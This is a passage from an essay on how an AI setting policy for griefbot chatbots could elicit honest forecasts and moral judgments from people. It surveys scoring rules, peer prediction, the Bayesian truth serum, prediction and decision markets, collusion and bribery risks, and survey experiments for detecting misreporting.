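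The AI doesn't have to check every forecast. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that a proper scoring rule stays proper even if there is only some chance of a check. The AI could ask for forecasts about a hundred towns and survey ten at random. But the guarantee assumes that people care only about their average payment, not about risk. It also covers only predictions and not moral judgments, since no survey can prove the founder wrong if he says that level 6 is right.

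### What an outside interest does to the payment

Someone with a stake in the AI's action weighs the lost pay against what a lie brings:

net gain from a lie = *g* × *w* × *d* − *b* × *d*²

Here *g* is what it would be worth to the person if the AI's forecast rose from 0 to 100%, and *w* is the weight of their report in that forecast. With a hundred equally weighted reports, *w* is 0.01. The net gain is largest when

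*d* = *g* × *w* / (2 × *b*)

With *b* at $50, a person with a $1,000 stake does best by saying 70% instead of 60%, a lie of 0.1. The lie earns them $1 and costs 50 cents. For a founder with a $1,000,000 stake, the formula gives a lie of 100, but a probability can't exceed 1, so he reports 100%. That earns him $4,000 and costs $8.

The AI would have to raise *b* to $50,000 to hold the founder to a lie of 0.1. If it can't tell who the founders are, it has to offer this to all hundred people and might owe them up to $5 million. Recruiting more people doesn't reduce the total, because with a thousand respondents, each has a tenth of the influence and needs a tenth of the pay. A larger panel does limit the damage from one liar, though. Even if the founder lies as much as he can, he moves the average of a hundred forecasts by only 0.4 of a percentage point, and the average of a thousand by 0.04.

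Coordination undoes this protection. Suppose fifty of the hundred respondents belong to a trade association, and each has a stake of $1,000. Acting alone, each would shift their forecast by 0.1. If they coordinate, each member's lie benefits all fifty, so the best shift is fifty times as large and all fifty move their forecasts to the end of the scale.

People with no stake can misreport too if someone covers their losses. If fifty respondents believe 60% and report 100%, each loses $8. The founder could reimburse them for $400 in total, and the forecast would rise by 20 points, which is worth $200,000 to him. The AI would have to raise *b* to $25,000 before the reimbursements cost him as much as he gained. Modest payments can therefore discourage carelessness and mild bias, but an organisation with millions at stake can outbid them. Keeping respondents' names secret helps, because the founder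 then doesn't know whom to reimburse.

### Subtracting the expert's stake

An AI that knows what an expert stands to gain can subtract it from the payment. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, describes a mayor who must choose between a ceremony in the park and one in a banquet hall. The mayor asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain, but the forecaster is related to the owner of the hall. An ordinary scoring rule leaves the forecaster with a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. Boutilier's *compensation rule* removes it:

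payment = proper score − expert's benefit from the decision

The rule pays the expert a score minus their benefit from the decision, so their total payoff is just the score. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal for an expert with a stake in the decision has this form.

Suppose the AI will allow free sale of the chatbots if the forecast is above 50% and require licences otherwise, and free sale is worth $1 million to the founder. The AI could charge him $1 million if it allows free sale, but he would then refuse to take part. It could instead pay him an extra $1 million if it requires licences. Either way, he would no longer care which policy it picks. With the payment, he would be willing to take part whatever he expected the AI to do without his forecast, but few governments would want to explain paying him.

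The founder doesn't need to know how the AI turns forecasts into decisions, as long as he trusts it to subtract the right amount. But the AI has to know what each possible decision is worth to him under each outcome. It can't rely on asking him, because he gains by understating his stake if it charges him for free sale, and by overstating it if it compensates him for licences. A believer's horror at the chatbots also has no market price that the AI could use instead.

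Boutilier also considers a decision-maker that knows the stakes only roughly. If it can place each benefit within a range of $10,000 and always uses the middle of the range, the expert can gain at most $10,000 by lying, which is small compared with a $1 million stake. Even so, under the quadratic rule, *b* would have to be $1 million to guarantee that no lie larger than 0.1 is worthwhile.

The harm may still be limited, because the expert gains only by changing the decision, and small lies can do that only when the honest forecast is close to the threshold, where the decision-maker is nearly indifferent between the options. Boutilier recommends using experts who have little stake in the decision or share the decision-maker's interests, or employees who can't refuse to give a forecast. For the chatbots, this suggests leaving founders and funeral directors off the panel but letting them submit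 facts for it to consider.

### Paying people by comparing their answers

Many useful answers can never be checked, and the verdict of 2046 won't be known until then. The AI could promise to pay forecasters in twenty years, but at 5% interest a promise of $50 is worth about $19 today. The penalty for lying shrinks in proportion, so a forecaster's best lie becomes 2.7 times as large.

One alternative is to compare people's answers with each other. The simplest version pays two people if their answers match, but this rewards giving the obvious answer. In Lehmann's example, someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture does better to write "lynx", because the other person probably won't know the species.

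Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a more careful method, *peer prediction*, in 2005. It treats each person's answer as a forecast of what another person will answer, and pays for its accuracy under a proper scoring rule. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (Han, Tao and colleagues, 2025) works through an example with 100 people that fits the chatbot case. Suppose the AI asks each person whether the chatbot helped a mourner they know, and that two thirds of mourners were helped. Someone who saw a good result expects 80% of the others to have seen one too, and someone who saw a bad result expects 60% of the others to have seen a bad one.

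The AI has these figures. It scores a person who answers "yes" as though they had forecast an 80% chance that each of the others would answer "yes", and a person who answers "no" as though they had forecast a 60% chance that each would answer "no". If everyone else is honest and the unit is $10, the expected payments are as follows.

| What the person saw | Pay for "yes" | Pay for "no" |
|---|---|---|
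| The chatbot helped | $6.80 | $3.60 |
| The chatbot did not help | $2.00 | $5.20 |

Honest answers pay best in both rows, even though "yes" is the more common answer. But it is also stable for all 100 people to always say "yes", and each then gets $9.20, compared with an average of $6.27 for honest answers.

Smaller groups can gain as well. A group that agrees to report "yes" before anyone knows what they will see gains on average from the AI's payments if it has at least 28 members, according to Han and colleagues' formula. With 40 members, each expects about $6.78. More cautious people might join only if they would do no worse whatever they saw, which requires 45 members. A campaign with an outside interest doesn't need to reach either number, because a member who saw a bad result loses at most $3.20 by lying, and the founder can easily refund that.

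The method has two further weaknesses in this setting. First, nobody knows the real values of the two-thirds, 80% and 60% figures for a product this new. Second, people's impressions come in degrees, but the method only accepts yes-or-no answers. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) shows that methods that are truthful for yes-or-no impressions generally fail when impressions vary continuously. A counsellor who thinks a chatbot did very slightly more harm than good expects almost the same answers from other people as one who thinks the opposite. If most people are likely to say "yes", she may earn more by saying "yes" too.

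### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) doesn't require the AI to know such figures in advance. It asks each person for their own answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. It then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, write out the score, which for a person who gives answer *k* is

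score = log(*x*ₖ / *y*ₖ) + sum over all answers *j* of *x*ⱼ × log(*p*ⱼ / *x*ⱼ)

Here *x*ⱼ is the share of people who gave answer *j*, and *p*ⱼ is this person's prediction of that share. *y*ₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer *k*, which is calculated by averaging their logarithms and exponentiating the result. The first part of the score rewards an answer that is more common than people predicted. The second part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

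Suppose 1,000 people say whether companies should be free to offer the chatbots. The 400 who say "yes" predict that 35% of respondents will say "yes", and the 600 who say "no" predict that 25% will.

| Answer | Actual share | Typical prediction | Surprise | Prediction | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 28.6% | +0.34 | −0.01 | +0.33 |
| No | 60% | 70.8% | −0.17 | −0.05 | −0.22 |

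The people who said "no" lost, but beforehand they had good reason to answer honestly. People who hold a view tend to think it is more common than others do. Someone whose real answer is "no" expects 75% of respondents to say the same and knows that supporters will predict a lower share. She therefore expects "no" to be slightly more common than predicted and to score +0.04, and a false "yes" to score −0.08. The same reasoning leads supporters to say "yes".

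This reasoning fails if a group can create the surprise itself. Suppose 100 of the 600 opponents secretly agree to say "yes" and leave their predictions unchanged. The share of "yes" answers rises to 50%, which nobody else foresaw, and the liars' scores rise from −0.22 to +0.41. The truth serum therefore rewards a secret campaign for succeeding, and the reward is larger when the secret is better kept.

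Mytsyk and colleagues prove that if the entire group agrees in advance on a symmetric way of answering, it can't earn a higher surprise score than it would by answering honestly. This result doesn't cover the hundred opponents, who profit at the expense of people outside their agreement.

They sampled many answers from a single language model and used the truth serum's score to train it out of *sycophancy*, the habit of adopting whatever view the user seems to hold. Without any correct answers to learn from, the model went from changing 23% of its answers under pressure from a user to changing 4%, and its accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. But samples from one model are less likely to conspire than a population of founders, believers and widowers, who don't all have the same background knowledge and some of whom are being paid to lie.

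### What the experiments tested

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of this kind and concluded that the evidence doesn't yet justify using them in science, business or policy. No method fully resists collusion. Most also assume that people start with the same beliefs and don't care what anyone does with their answers. The second assumption is false by definition for anyone with an outside interest.

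The results for peer prediction itself are discouraging. In a 2014 experiment that Lehmann describes, players repeatedly received a simple signal and could report it truthfully or falsely. They soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more than honest ones. Players paid a flat fee were more honest. The game made collusion unusually easy, and telling the truth required no effort, so the result may exaggerate the problem.

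In most experiments on the truth serum, researchers didn't explain how it worked and told people only that honest answers would earn the most. Lehmann calls this the *intimidation method*. It works fairly well. In one experiment, people who only had to state how much they would give to charity said 77% of their earnings, while people who actually had to give gave 44%. Those who were told that honesty would earn them more said 47%. In another, 81% said they would vote for a donation when nothing depended on their answer, 66% said so after hearing about the truth serum, and 40% voted for it when the donation was real.

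One of these experiments gave people a small outside interest in exaggerating. Researchers showed them a list of names, some invented, and paid them for each name they claimed to recognise. Telling them that honesty would pay removed almost all the resulting exaggeration. But the message works because people believe it, and it isn't always true. The founder could hire someone to read Prelec's paper and find this out, but the widower would probably believe the AI.

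The evidence for *peer betting* is better because its designers explained the rewards in full. People in effect bet on how many others will choose each answer. In an experiment described by Lehmann, participants had to work out which of two boxes was the right one, and could do unpaid tasks to gain more information. Those who bet on their peers did more of these tasks than those paid a flat fee, though fewer than those who bet on the truth. Doing more tasks made participants more accurate.

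Researchers have also tried the truth serum on philosophical and moral questions. Lehmann reports that it changed the answers to four of seven philosophical questions in one study, while a follow-up with different questions found no effect. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) used it for judgments about the fairness of algorithms, with a $5 "honesty bonus" for the top 10% of scores. The theory assumes that people value each extra point of score equally, but with such a bonus, a participant trying to reach the top 10% may prefer a risky answer to an honest one. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) develops methods under which honesty is best for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one. These methods would work for people who dislike risk, but still not for people with a stake in the AI's action.

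Developers could use similar payments for the labellers who compare chatbot answers. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan proposed a method meant to reward both effort and honesty, but had not yet proved that it did.

### Forecasting what better-informed people will say

A prediction of the 2046 verdict needs to be scored against something that exists now. *Reciprocal scoring* pays forecasters for predicting the median forecast of another group. In a trial that Lehmann reviews, 1,284 people made ten forecasts. Some were paid for predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records. Those paid this way were more accurate than people on a flat fee, and about as accurate as people whose pay depended on the actual outcomes. A drawback is that a hospice nurse who knows something the superforecasters don't would earn more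 by leaving it out of the forecast.

*Choice-matching* links a question whose answer can't be checked to one whose answer can. The AI could ask each person for a forecast for 2046 and another for next year, then base part of her pay on how accurate the next-year forecasts were among people who gave the same 2046 forecast. Someone who expects opinion to turn against the chatbots should want to be grouped with others who expect the same, because they will probably make the next-year forecasts she considers most accurate. The method requires people to believe that the answers to the two questions are related. In a Warsaw study that linked support for solar panels with donations to reforestation, only 54% of participants thought the two rose together, and 25% thought the opposite.

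*Self-resolving markets* make the forecasters provide their own reference point. In an ordinary *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a 30% chance. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a version for questions without a known outcome. People make forecasts one at a time, and each sees all the earlier ones. After every forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability, say 5%. The last forecast then serves as the "outcome" for scoring the others, except for the last few people, who get a flat fee. Everyone else receives

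payment = *r* × log(*q* / *q*₀) + (1 − *r*) × log((1 − *q*) / (1 − *q*₀))

where *q*₀ is the forecast a person found, *q* is the one they left and *r* is the last one. Suppose a counsellor raises the forecast from 50% to 60%, with a unit of $100. If the market closes at 70%, she earns about $6. If it closes at 40%, she loses about $6. People who merely repeat the current number earn nothing, so agreeing to say the same thing doesn't pay.

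The last forecaster has seen everything the others revealed, so that forecast is a reasonable stand-in for the truth. Because the last few people receive a flat fee, several new pieces of information arrive between any scored forecast and the final one used to score it. This new information dilutes the influence anyone could have by misleading later forecasters. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasts are then stable, provided people share the same background beliefs, don't mind risk and each have some independent information.

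A cruder market that pays according to its own closing price is much easier to manipulate. If supporters of the chatbots push the price to 90%, a sceptic who bets against them can't count on ever being proved right, and may earn more by betting with them. The random ending reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, because if ten of fifty forecasters are manipulators, one of them will make the last forecast about a fifth of the time.

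The danger is greater when the AI acts on the last forecast. Suppose the founder believes 60% and reports 99%. With a unit of $100, he expects to lose about $118 if his forecast counts for payment and later forecasters correct his report. But he has a 5% chance of being last, in which case he gets the flat fee and the AI acts on his 99%. With a stake of $1 million, that chance alone is worth $19,500 to him.

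In *Carroll Mechanisms*, Brown and McCormick (2026) consider using such markets for group decisions and list five assumptions that worried them, including that traders don't care about the outcome, that they share the same background beliefs and that their predictions don't affect what happens. They also consider two camps that see the world differently. If the last forecaster comes from one camp and ignores the other, the other camp's members lose money however honest they were, so they will change their forecasts. If people can trade anonymously, one person could make the last several trades under different names. Having trusted people make the last forecasts would partly solve these problems, but the AI would then depend on finding people whom both camps trust.

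### When forecasts choose the action

In a *decision market*, people forecast the result of each option, and the decision-maker uses the forecasts to choose. For the chatbot policy, forecasters could estimate the chance that most people will be satisfied after five years under licences, and the same chance under free sale. The AI would then adopt the option with the higher estimate. Five years later, it could score the forecasts for that option but not for the other, because nobody would know how the other would have turned out.

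This gap can reward lying even when nobody has an outside interest. Suppose the current estimates are 60% for licences and 50% for free sale, and the AI pays for improvements under the quadratic rule, with *b* at $1,000. A forecaster knows that the true chances are 65% and 20%. If she reports both, the AI picks licences and she expects only $2.50, because the estimate for licences was nearly right. If she reports 10% for licences and 20% for free sale, the AI picks free sale, she expects $90 for correcting a badly wrong estimate, and no one tests her lie about licences. Society gets the policy with a 20% chance of success instead of the one with 65%.

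*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) explains how random choice can restore the incentive to be honest. The AI gives every option some chance of being selected, however small, and divides each payment by the selected option's chance. Suppose it picks the better-looking option 99% of the time and the other 1%. An honest forecaster now expects $2.50 for licences plus $90 for free sale, whichever option she makes more likely to be selected. The false 10% forecast for licences would reduce her expected pay by $302.50.

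To keep forecasters honest, the AI has to make a random choice that, one time in a hundred, leads it to adopt a policy it expects to fail. When it does, it multiplies all payments by a hundred. The honest forecaster then gets $21,000 if free sale fails, as she predicted it probably would, and owes $39,000 if it succeeds. These sums grow if the AI makes the random choice less often. In Wang and Pfeiffer's version, people buy contracts in advance, which covers their largest possible loss, but a widow probably doesn't have that much to deposit.

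A random policy for a whole country would also be hard to defend. The AI could instead assign the two policies to towns at random for a few years, which would reveal something about both. It could also score people on something that doesn't depend on the decision. In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) have the decision-maker keep some evidence private and pay people for predicting it. For example, the AI could confidentially survey people who have lived with a chatbot for a year, ask forecasters to predict the results, and then choose the policy that looks best every time. The survey has to be a good guide to how the policies would turn out, and its results must not leak.

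None of these repairs addresses outside interests. Random choice makes forecasters indifferent to the selection only in terms of their pay. The founder still earns more from free sale, and would accept a $302.50 loss to make it the likely choice.

### How long a manipulated price lasts

Defenders of prediction markets argue that manipulation corrects itself, because a false price gives other traders a chance to profit. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this on 817 markets on Manifold, a website where people then traded in a currency they could convert into donations to charity. The researchers bought enough contracts to raise the price by 5 percentage points in some randomly chosen markets and lower it by 5 points in others, and they left the rest alone.

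| Time after the trades | Remaining gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One week | 7.5 |
| 30 days | 6.9 |
| 60 days | 5.6 |

Other traders corrected part of the distortion quickly and then slowed down. Rasooly and Rozzi attribute this to traders learning partly from the price itself, so that a false price changes some people's beliefs. In markets with more traders, 33% of the distortion disappeared within a week, compared with 17% in smaller markets. The figure was 47% for questions that also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus and 23% for the others, though that difference could be due to chance. An independent estimate may protect a market by giving traders something to compare the price with.

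These markets were small, with 27 traders on average at the time of the trades, and the researchers excluded any that would have cost more than about $2 to move by 5 points. A follow-up on 110 markets that used a currency exchangeable for dollars found the same pattern over six days, at an average cost of about $16 a trade. Larger markets might be harder to manipulate. But all the markets in the main experiment concerned events due by the end of 2025, and Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that very long-range markets are easier to manipulate. A market on the verdict of 2046 would probably have few traders, no outside estimate and no result for two decades.

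In an earlier experiment at a racetrack, by contrast, the effect of large random bets seemed to disappear within about 20 minutes. Bettors there had seen many similar races and would soon learn the result. An AI that uses market prices should therefore use them only for questions that have many traders and will be answered soon. Averaging the price over a week would do little to correct a distortion that lasts two months.

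### Paying on a verdict that the AI helped to create

Boutilier's weather forecaster can influence where the ceremony takes place but not whether it rains, whereas a forecaster of moral verdicts can influence the policy and, through it, the verdict that determines the payment. In the earlier example, a level of *a* leads society to endorse 3 + 0.5*a*. If one person alone determines the forecast and reports 8 instead of 6, society later endorses 7. The report is then off by one point instead of two, so the quadratic rule imposes only a quarter of the intended penalty. If each point in the level raised the verdict by 0.9 of a point, the penalty would be 1% of the intended one.

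Dividing the influence among many people restores most of the penalty for a lone liar. With a hundred equally weighted forecasters, one who reports 8 instead of 6 raises the level by 0.02 and the verdict by 0.01, and is penalized for an error of 1.99 points. A campaign that controls all the reports again faces only a quarter of the full penalty.

Paying for accuracy can even lead honest forecasters to amplify a campaign. Suppose a fifth of the forecasters report 10 and the rest report 6. The average is 6.8, and society would come to endorse 6.4. Forecasters who notice the campaign and want to be accurate will raise their forecasts, which raises the average further. The process settles with the average at 7.33 and the honest group accurately forecasting that society will endorse 6.67.

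The AI could avoid this by paying only for forecasts of opinion in the next year and leaving the level unchanged until the results are in. But skill in short-term prediction may not carry over to 2046. The AI could instead ask what society would endorse if the level were 4 and if it were 8. Honest answers in this example would be 5 and 7, and the AI could work out that 6 is the only level society would later endorse. To pay for such answers, it would need the random choices of a decision market and a way to deal with people who care which level it picks.

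If people come to endorse whatever they grow up with, the honest answers are 4 and 8. The AI would then have no reason to prefer one level to the other, and the government would have to decide on other grounds, such as how the mourners fare.

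## Testing for misreporting and limiting the damage

A designer who has decided how to collect, combine and pay for reports still doesn't know how many of them are false, and there is no record of what each respondent believes. People misreport strategically only because the AI will act on their answers, so a forecaster can test whether those answers change when the AI's plans change.

### Telling half the respondents that their answers count

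The forecaster should first split respondents randomly into two groups. It tells one group that the AI will use their ratings to set the level for the chatbots, and tells the other that the AI won't use theirs. Both statements have to be true. Because the split is random, the groups should hold much the same views, so a large gap between their ratings must come from what they were told.

Suppose each group has 1,000 people. Those whose ratings count give an average of 5.6, and the others give 5.0. Individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so

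standard error of the gap = √(2.5²/1,000 + 2.5²/1,000) = 0.11

The gap of 0.6 is more than five standard errors, so chance alone would almost never produce it. The true effect of the message is probably between 0.4 and 0.8 of a point.

This doesn't reveal who is lying, because each person heard only one message and nobody knows what the founder would have reported after hearing the other. The gap would be the same whether 15% of people added 4 points each or everyone added 0.6. The full spread of ratings can help distinguish these cases, because a few large exaggerations would produce many more 10s than small ones by everyone.

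An auditor who compares only averages can miss exaggeration. Suppose half the people believe in level 3 and half in level 7. If those whose ratings don't count report these levels and those whose ratings count report 0 and 10, both groups average 5, but the standard deviation is 2 in the first group and 5 in the second.

A few determined liars are harder to find. If 1% of people add 4 points each, the gap between the groups is only 0.04 points, and the forecaster would need about 60,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. The forecaster can instead separately test people with an obvious outside interest. With 100 company employees in each group, a gap of one point would be nearly three standard errors. But the founder may realize he is being tested and report 10 even when told his rating won't count, so that the two groups look alike.

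Some people won't believe the message. Suppose 60% of the first group and 20% of the second think their ratings will count. The message changed the beliefs of only 40% of people. If it affects ratings only through that belief, it changed those people's ratings by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 points on average. After people give their ratings, the forecaster should therefore ask whether they expect the survey to affect the level and whether they expect their own answer to matter.

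The message might also change who takes part. *Informing respondents that their response may increase their chance of influencing policy* (Lundmark and Theorin, 2022) describes a planned experiment on this question. The forecaster should give the message only after people have agreed to take part, so that the groups stay comparable, and then count how many in each group drop out.

The AI can break its promise to the second group by correcting for the gap between the groups. If it decides that the gap of 0.6 is exaggeration and subtracts it from 5.6, the level becomes 5.0, which comes entirely from the answers it promised to ignore. The forecaster should tell this group that it will use their answers only to check the survey. If the check finds a problem, it should collect new evidence in a different way instead of adjusting the old average.

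### When people think harder because their answers count

The groups' averages can differ even if nobody lies, because people may take more care when their answers matter. Suppose careful ratings average 5.6, while careless ones average 3.6 because hurried people click near the start of the scale. If 30% of the people whose ratings don't count are careless, and everyone in the other group is careful, the averages are again 5.0 and 5.6. The better figure is then 5.6, even though it came from people with a reason to lie.

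Economists have studied such effects in surveys about what people would pay for public goods. They call a survey *consequential* if respondents believe it may affect what happens. In *What are the consequences of consequentiality?*, Herriges, Kling and colleagues used a survey about lakes in Iowa and found that people who considered it irrelevant to policy answered differently from those who thought it counted at least a little. In a tourism survey of 927 French residents, Voltaire, Boto-García and Leplat found that people who believed more strongly that their answers would count engaged more with the choices, were more sensitive to cost and were willing to pay less. Believing that a survey matters therefore doesn't always inflate the answers.

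These studies compare people who held different beliefs, and those who trust surveys may simply be more careful. The pattern also varies with the type of question. In *The Effects of Consequentiality in Binary- and Multinomial-Choice Surveys*, Interis and Petrolia (2014) offered some respondents two options and others several. Among respondents offered several, only those who thought the survey at least somewhat likely to affect policy answered as economic theory predicts. They found no such sharp divide among respondents offered two.

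Believing that an answer counts is also only one condition for honesty. *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard view that people have reason to answer truthfully if they face a single yes-or-no question, believe the survey may affect policy, and would have to pay if the policy went ahead. For example, the AI could ask, "Would you vote to license the chatbots if it raised your taxes by $40 a year?" Someone who values licensing at $60 gains by saying yes, someone who values it at $20 gains by saying no, and neither is asked for an amount they could exaggerate. In a field experiment reported in *Consequentiality*, people voted on a public good, and the results were consistent with this kind of theory.

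Because a moral rating from 0 to 10 isn't a yes-or-no question and carries no payment, telling people that their ratings count may make them more careful but also give them a reason to exaggerate. Switching to the tax question would remove much of that reason, but each answer would show only whether a person values licensing at more or less than the stated price. The answers can also be erratic. In the 120 datasets that Whitehead and colleagues examined, more people accepted the higher price in 22% of comparisons between two prices. Small samples may explain much of this, since each price had only 71 respondents on average. The tax question also measures what licensing is worth to people, which may differ from what they think is right.

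A gap can arise even among people who are careful and sincere. Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Social preferences or sacred values?*, asked people how much money to give to charity and varied the chance that the decision would take effect. In the laboratory, people sealed their decisions in envelopes, and the researchers shredded some of them unopened. People gave 50% more as their decision became less likely to take effect, and 33% more in an online version where the researchers could see every decision. Decision times suggested that a reluctance to think hard didn't explain the change.

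Chen and Schonger point out that someone who cared only about consequences would give the same amount whatever the odds of it taking effect, because lower odds reduce the costs and benefits in the same proportion. Someone who cared only about doing their duty would also give the same amount. But many people care about both. Suppose access to a chatbot is worth $300 to a widower, but he feels that approving of the chatbots dishonours the dead, so saying yes bothers him as much as losing $100, whether or not his answer takes effect. If his answer decides the matter, he says yes. If it has only a one-in-five chance of taking effect, access is worth $60 in expectation, and he says no. Neither answer is a lie, and it isn't obvious which one better predicts what he will endorse after living with the chatbots for twenty years.

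To tell careful thought from steering, the forecaster can include questions that people have less reason to slant. *Economic evaluations and partisan faultfinding*, which uses daily Gallup data, found that political identity was most likely to influence answers about society as a whole and less likely to influence answers about people's own finances. The forecaster could ask how often respondents used a chatbot last week and last month. People who are thinking harder should contradict themselves less on such questions, whereas people who are only steering would mainly change their ratings. The paper also found that other survey questions can influence answers about personal finances, so the forecaster should ask the personal questions first.

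The forecaster can also change which kind of answer counts, as Cen and colleagues did when they told some music listeners that likes mattered and others that listening time did. It could tell half the people whose answers count that the AI will use their ratings, and the other half that it will use their reasons. More careful thought should affect both ratings and reasons in each half, but people who want to steer the AI would mainly change whichever they were told it uses.

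### Asking the same people again

The next check is to repeat the questions some days later. Honest people sometimes change their answers, so rating the chatbots at 3 and then at 8 doesn't prove that someone lied. A forecaster needs data on how often honest answers change before it can identify unusual changes.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed, for example, in the years of life they would gain and the number of people who depended on them. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions came up in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order so that people wouldn't recognise the questions.

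The larger of the two experiments analysed 52 people. They departed from their usual choice 12 to 14% of the time on controversial questions, and 1% of the time or less when nearly everyone agreed. Across both experiments, the range for controversial questions was 10 to 18%, according to the paper's summary. Only five of the 52 people never contradicted themselves on a repeated question, so a filter that removed anyone who contradicted themselves would have removed the other 47, none of whom had any apparent reason to lie.

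Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. On one controversial question, people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. Their answers were less stable when their responses to other questions suggested that they saw the two patients as about equally deserving. So an AI that discarded unstable answers would lose evidence about the hardest cases, where it most needs to learn how people weigh one consideration against another.

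These figures understate how often two answers from the same person will differ. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time will give different answers on two occasions with probability 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or 24%. The average across people is somewhat lower when some are much steadier than others. An auditor who asks a controversial yes-or-no question about the chatbots twice might expect about a fifth of people to change their answer, even if nobody is misreporting strategically.

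Instability also makes close majorities harder to interpret. One patient received 52.9% of the choices, and Boerstler and colleagues caution that such a lead is uncertain when people change their answers so often. The sample of 52 people is at least as good a reason for doubt, because it gives a margin of error of roughly ten points either way. Random changes in both directions would make a real majority look smaller but wouldn't by themselves reverse it.

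Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers to repeated questions 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session to see which patient features that person relied on. Some people relied increasingly on the feature they considered most important. Others kept weighing many features in much the same way, even though their individual answers changed. A third group changed how much weight they gave to different features.

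Someone who begins by considering eight features and ends up considering two may have worked out what matters, or may be tired. An AI should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but as Keswani and colleagues point out, it can't tell which is which from the choices alone. They recommend also asking people for their reasons. If the widower moves from 2 to 7 and explains that talking to the imitation helped him sleep, the forecaster has something to investigate. The founder can invent a reason, so asking for one helps more with distinguishing change from noise than with catching lies.

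Adapting the questions to earlier answers won't necessarily help either. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated a method that picks the next question that should be most informative. When answers were unstable or noisy, it sometimes did no better than asking questions at random, and sometimes worse.

Repeating the question is most useful when combined with the first test. If people only waver, about as many should switch from no to yes as from yes to no, even when one answer is much more common. Suppose the forecaster asks both groups of 1,000 people twice whether they support loose limits, and tells each group just before the second round whether its answers count.

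| Group | No to yes | Yes to no | Net gain for yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers don't count | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Answers count | 160 | 90 | 70 |

The difference of 70 is about 3.3 standard errors, so wavering is an unlikely explanation. A persuasive news story between the two rounds would probably have moved both groups. The remaining explanations are steering, more careful thought and the mixed motives that Chen and Schonger studied.

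A consistent liar passes this test easily. The founder can report 10 every time and would then look more reliable than a counsellor who finds the question difficult.

### Looking for opinions that people hide

The first test misses people like the churchgoer, who hide their real view whether or not the AI will use their answer. To find this kind of concealment, the forecaster can let people answer without revealing their own opinion to anyone.

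In a *list experiment*, people report how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Half the respondents see four ordinary statements. The other half see the same four plus a fifth statement, such as "companies should be free to sell chatbots that imitate dead relatives". If the first half agree with 1.9 statements on average and the second half with 2.3, about 40% of people agree with the fifth. Nobody can tell whether a particular person agrees with the fifth, unless that person agrees with all the statements or none.

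*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) describes a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 election. A list experiment and a direct question gave similar estimates of how many people had received money from a politician or party. But the list experiment gave a clearly higher estimate of how many had voted for someone because of the money. People seem to have been willing to admit that they took the money, but not that it affected their vote.

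Blair and colleagues argue that people misreport out of sensitivity only if four things are true. They have someone in mind who might judge or punish them, they think this person could learn or guess their answer, they think they know which answer the person wants, and they expect to suffer for giving a different one. All four may be true of a churchgoer whose neighbours might hear about the answer. The founder has a different motive, because he isn't afraid of anyone finding out that he wants loose limits.

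Concealment may also be less common than researchers expect. Blair and colleagues compared list experiments with direct questions across 264 studies in which researchers had predicted misreporting. The differences were typically below 10 percentage points, and for questions about prejudice they were close to zero. In authoritarian countries, however, direct questions overstated support for the regime by about 14 points on average. How much people conceal their views of the chatbots probably depends on their community, because someone in a strict congregation might suffer for approving of them, while few people in a large city would.

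List experiments are also imprecise. A typical one needs about 28,000 respondents to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000. Direct answers may therefore be closer to the truth even if they are biased. According to *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, a list experiment is the better choice only if the bias in direct answers exceeds 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 respondents, or 3.9 with 2,000. Giving everyone two different lists, with the sensitive statement on only one, roughly halves the variance.

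*Randomised response* hides individual answers in a different way. Blair, Imai and Zhou (2015), in *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique*, trace the method to a 1965 paper by Warner and note that researchers have used it surprisingly rarely. Suppose each person spins a wheel that only they can see. With probability 3/4 they respond to "companies should be free to sell these chatbots", and with probability 1/4 to "companies should not be free to sell these chatbots". The forecaster sees only a yes or a no. If a share *p* of people approve and everyone is honest, then

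share of yes answers = ¾ × *p* + ¼ × (1 − *p*) = ¼ + ½ × *p*

If 45% of the answers are yes, *p* is (0.45 − 0.25)/0.5, so 40% of people approve. A yes from the churchgoer raises the probability that he approves from 40% to only 67%, which lets him plausibly deny that he approves. But the forecaster needs about four times as many respondents to match the precision of a direct question.

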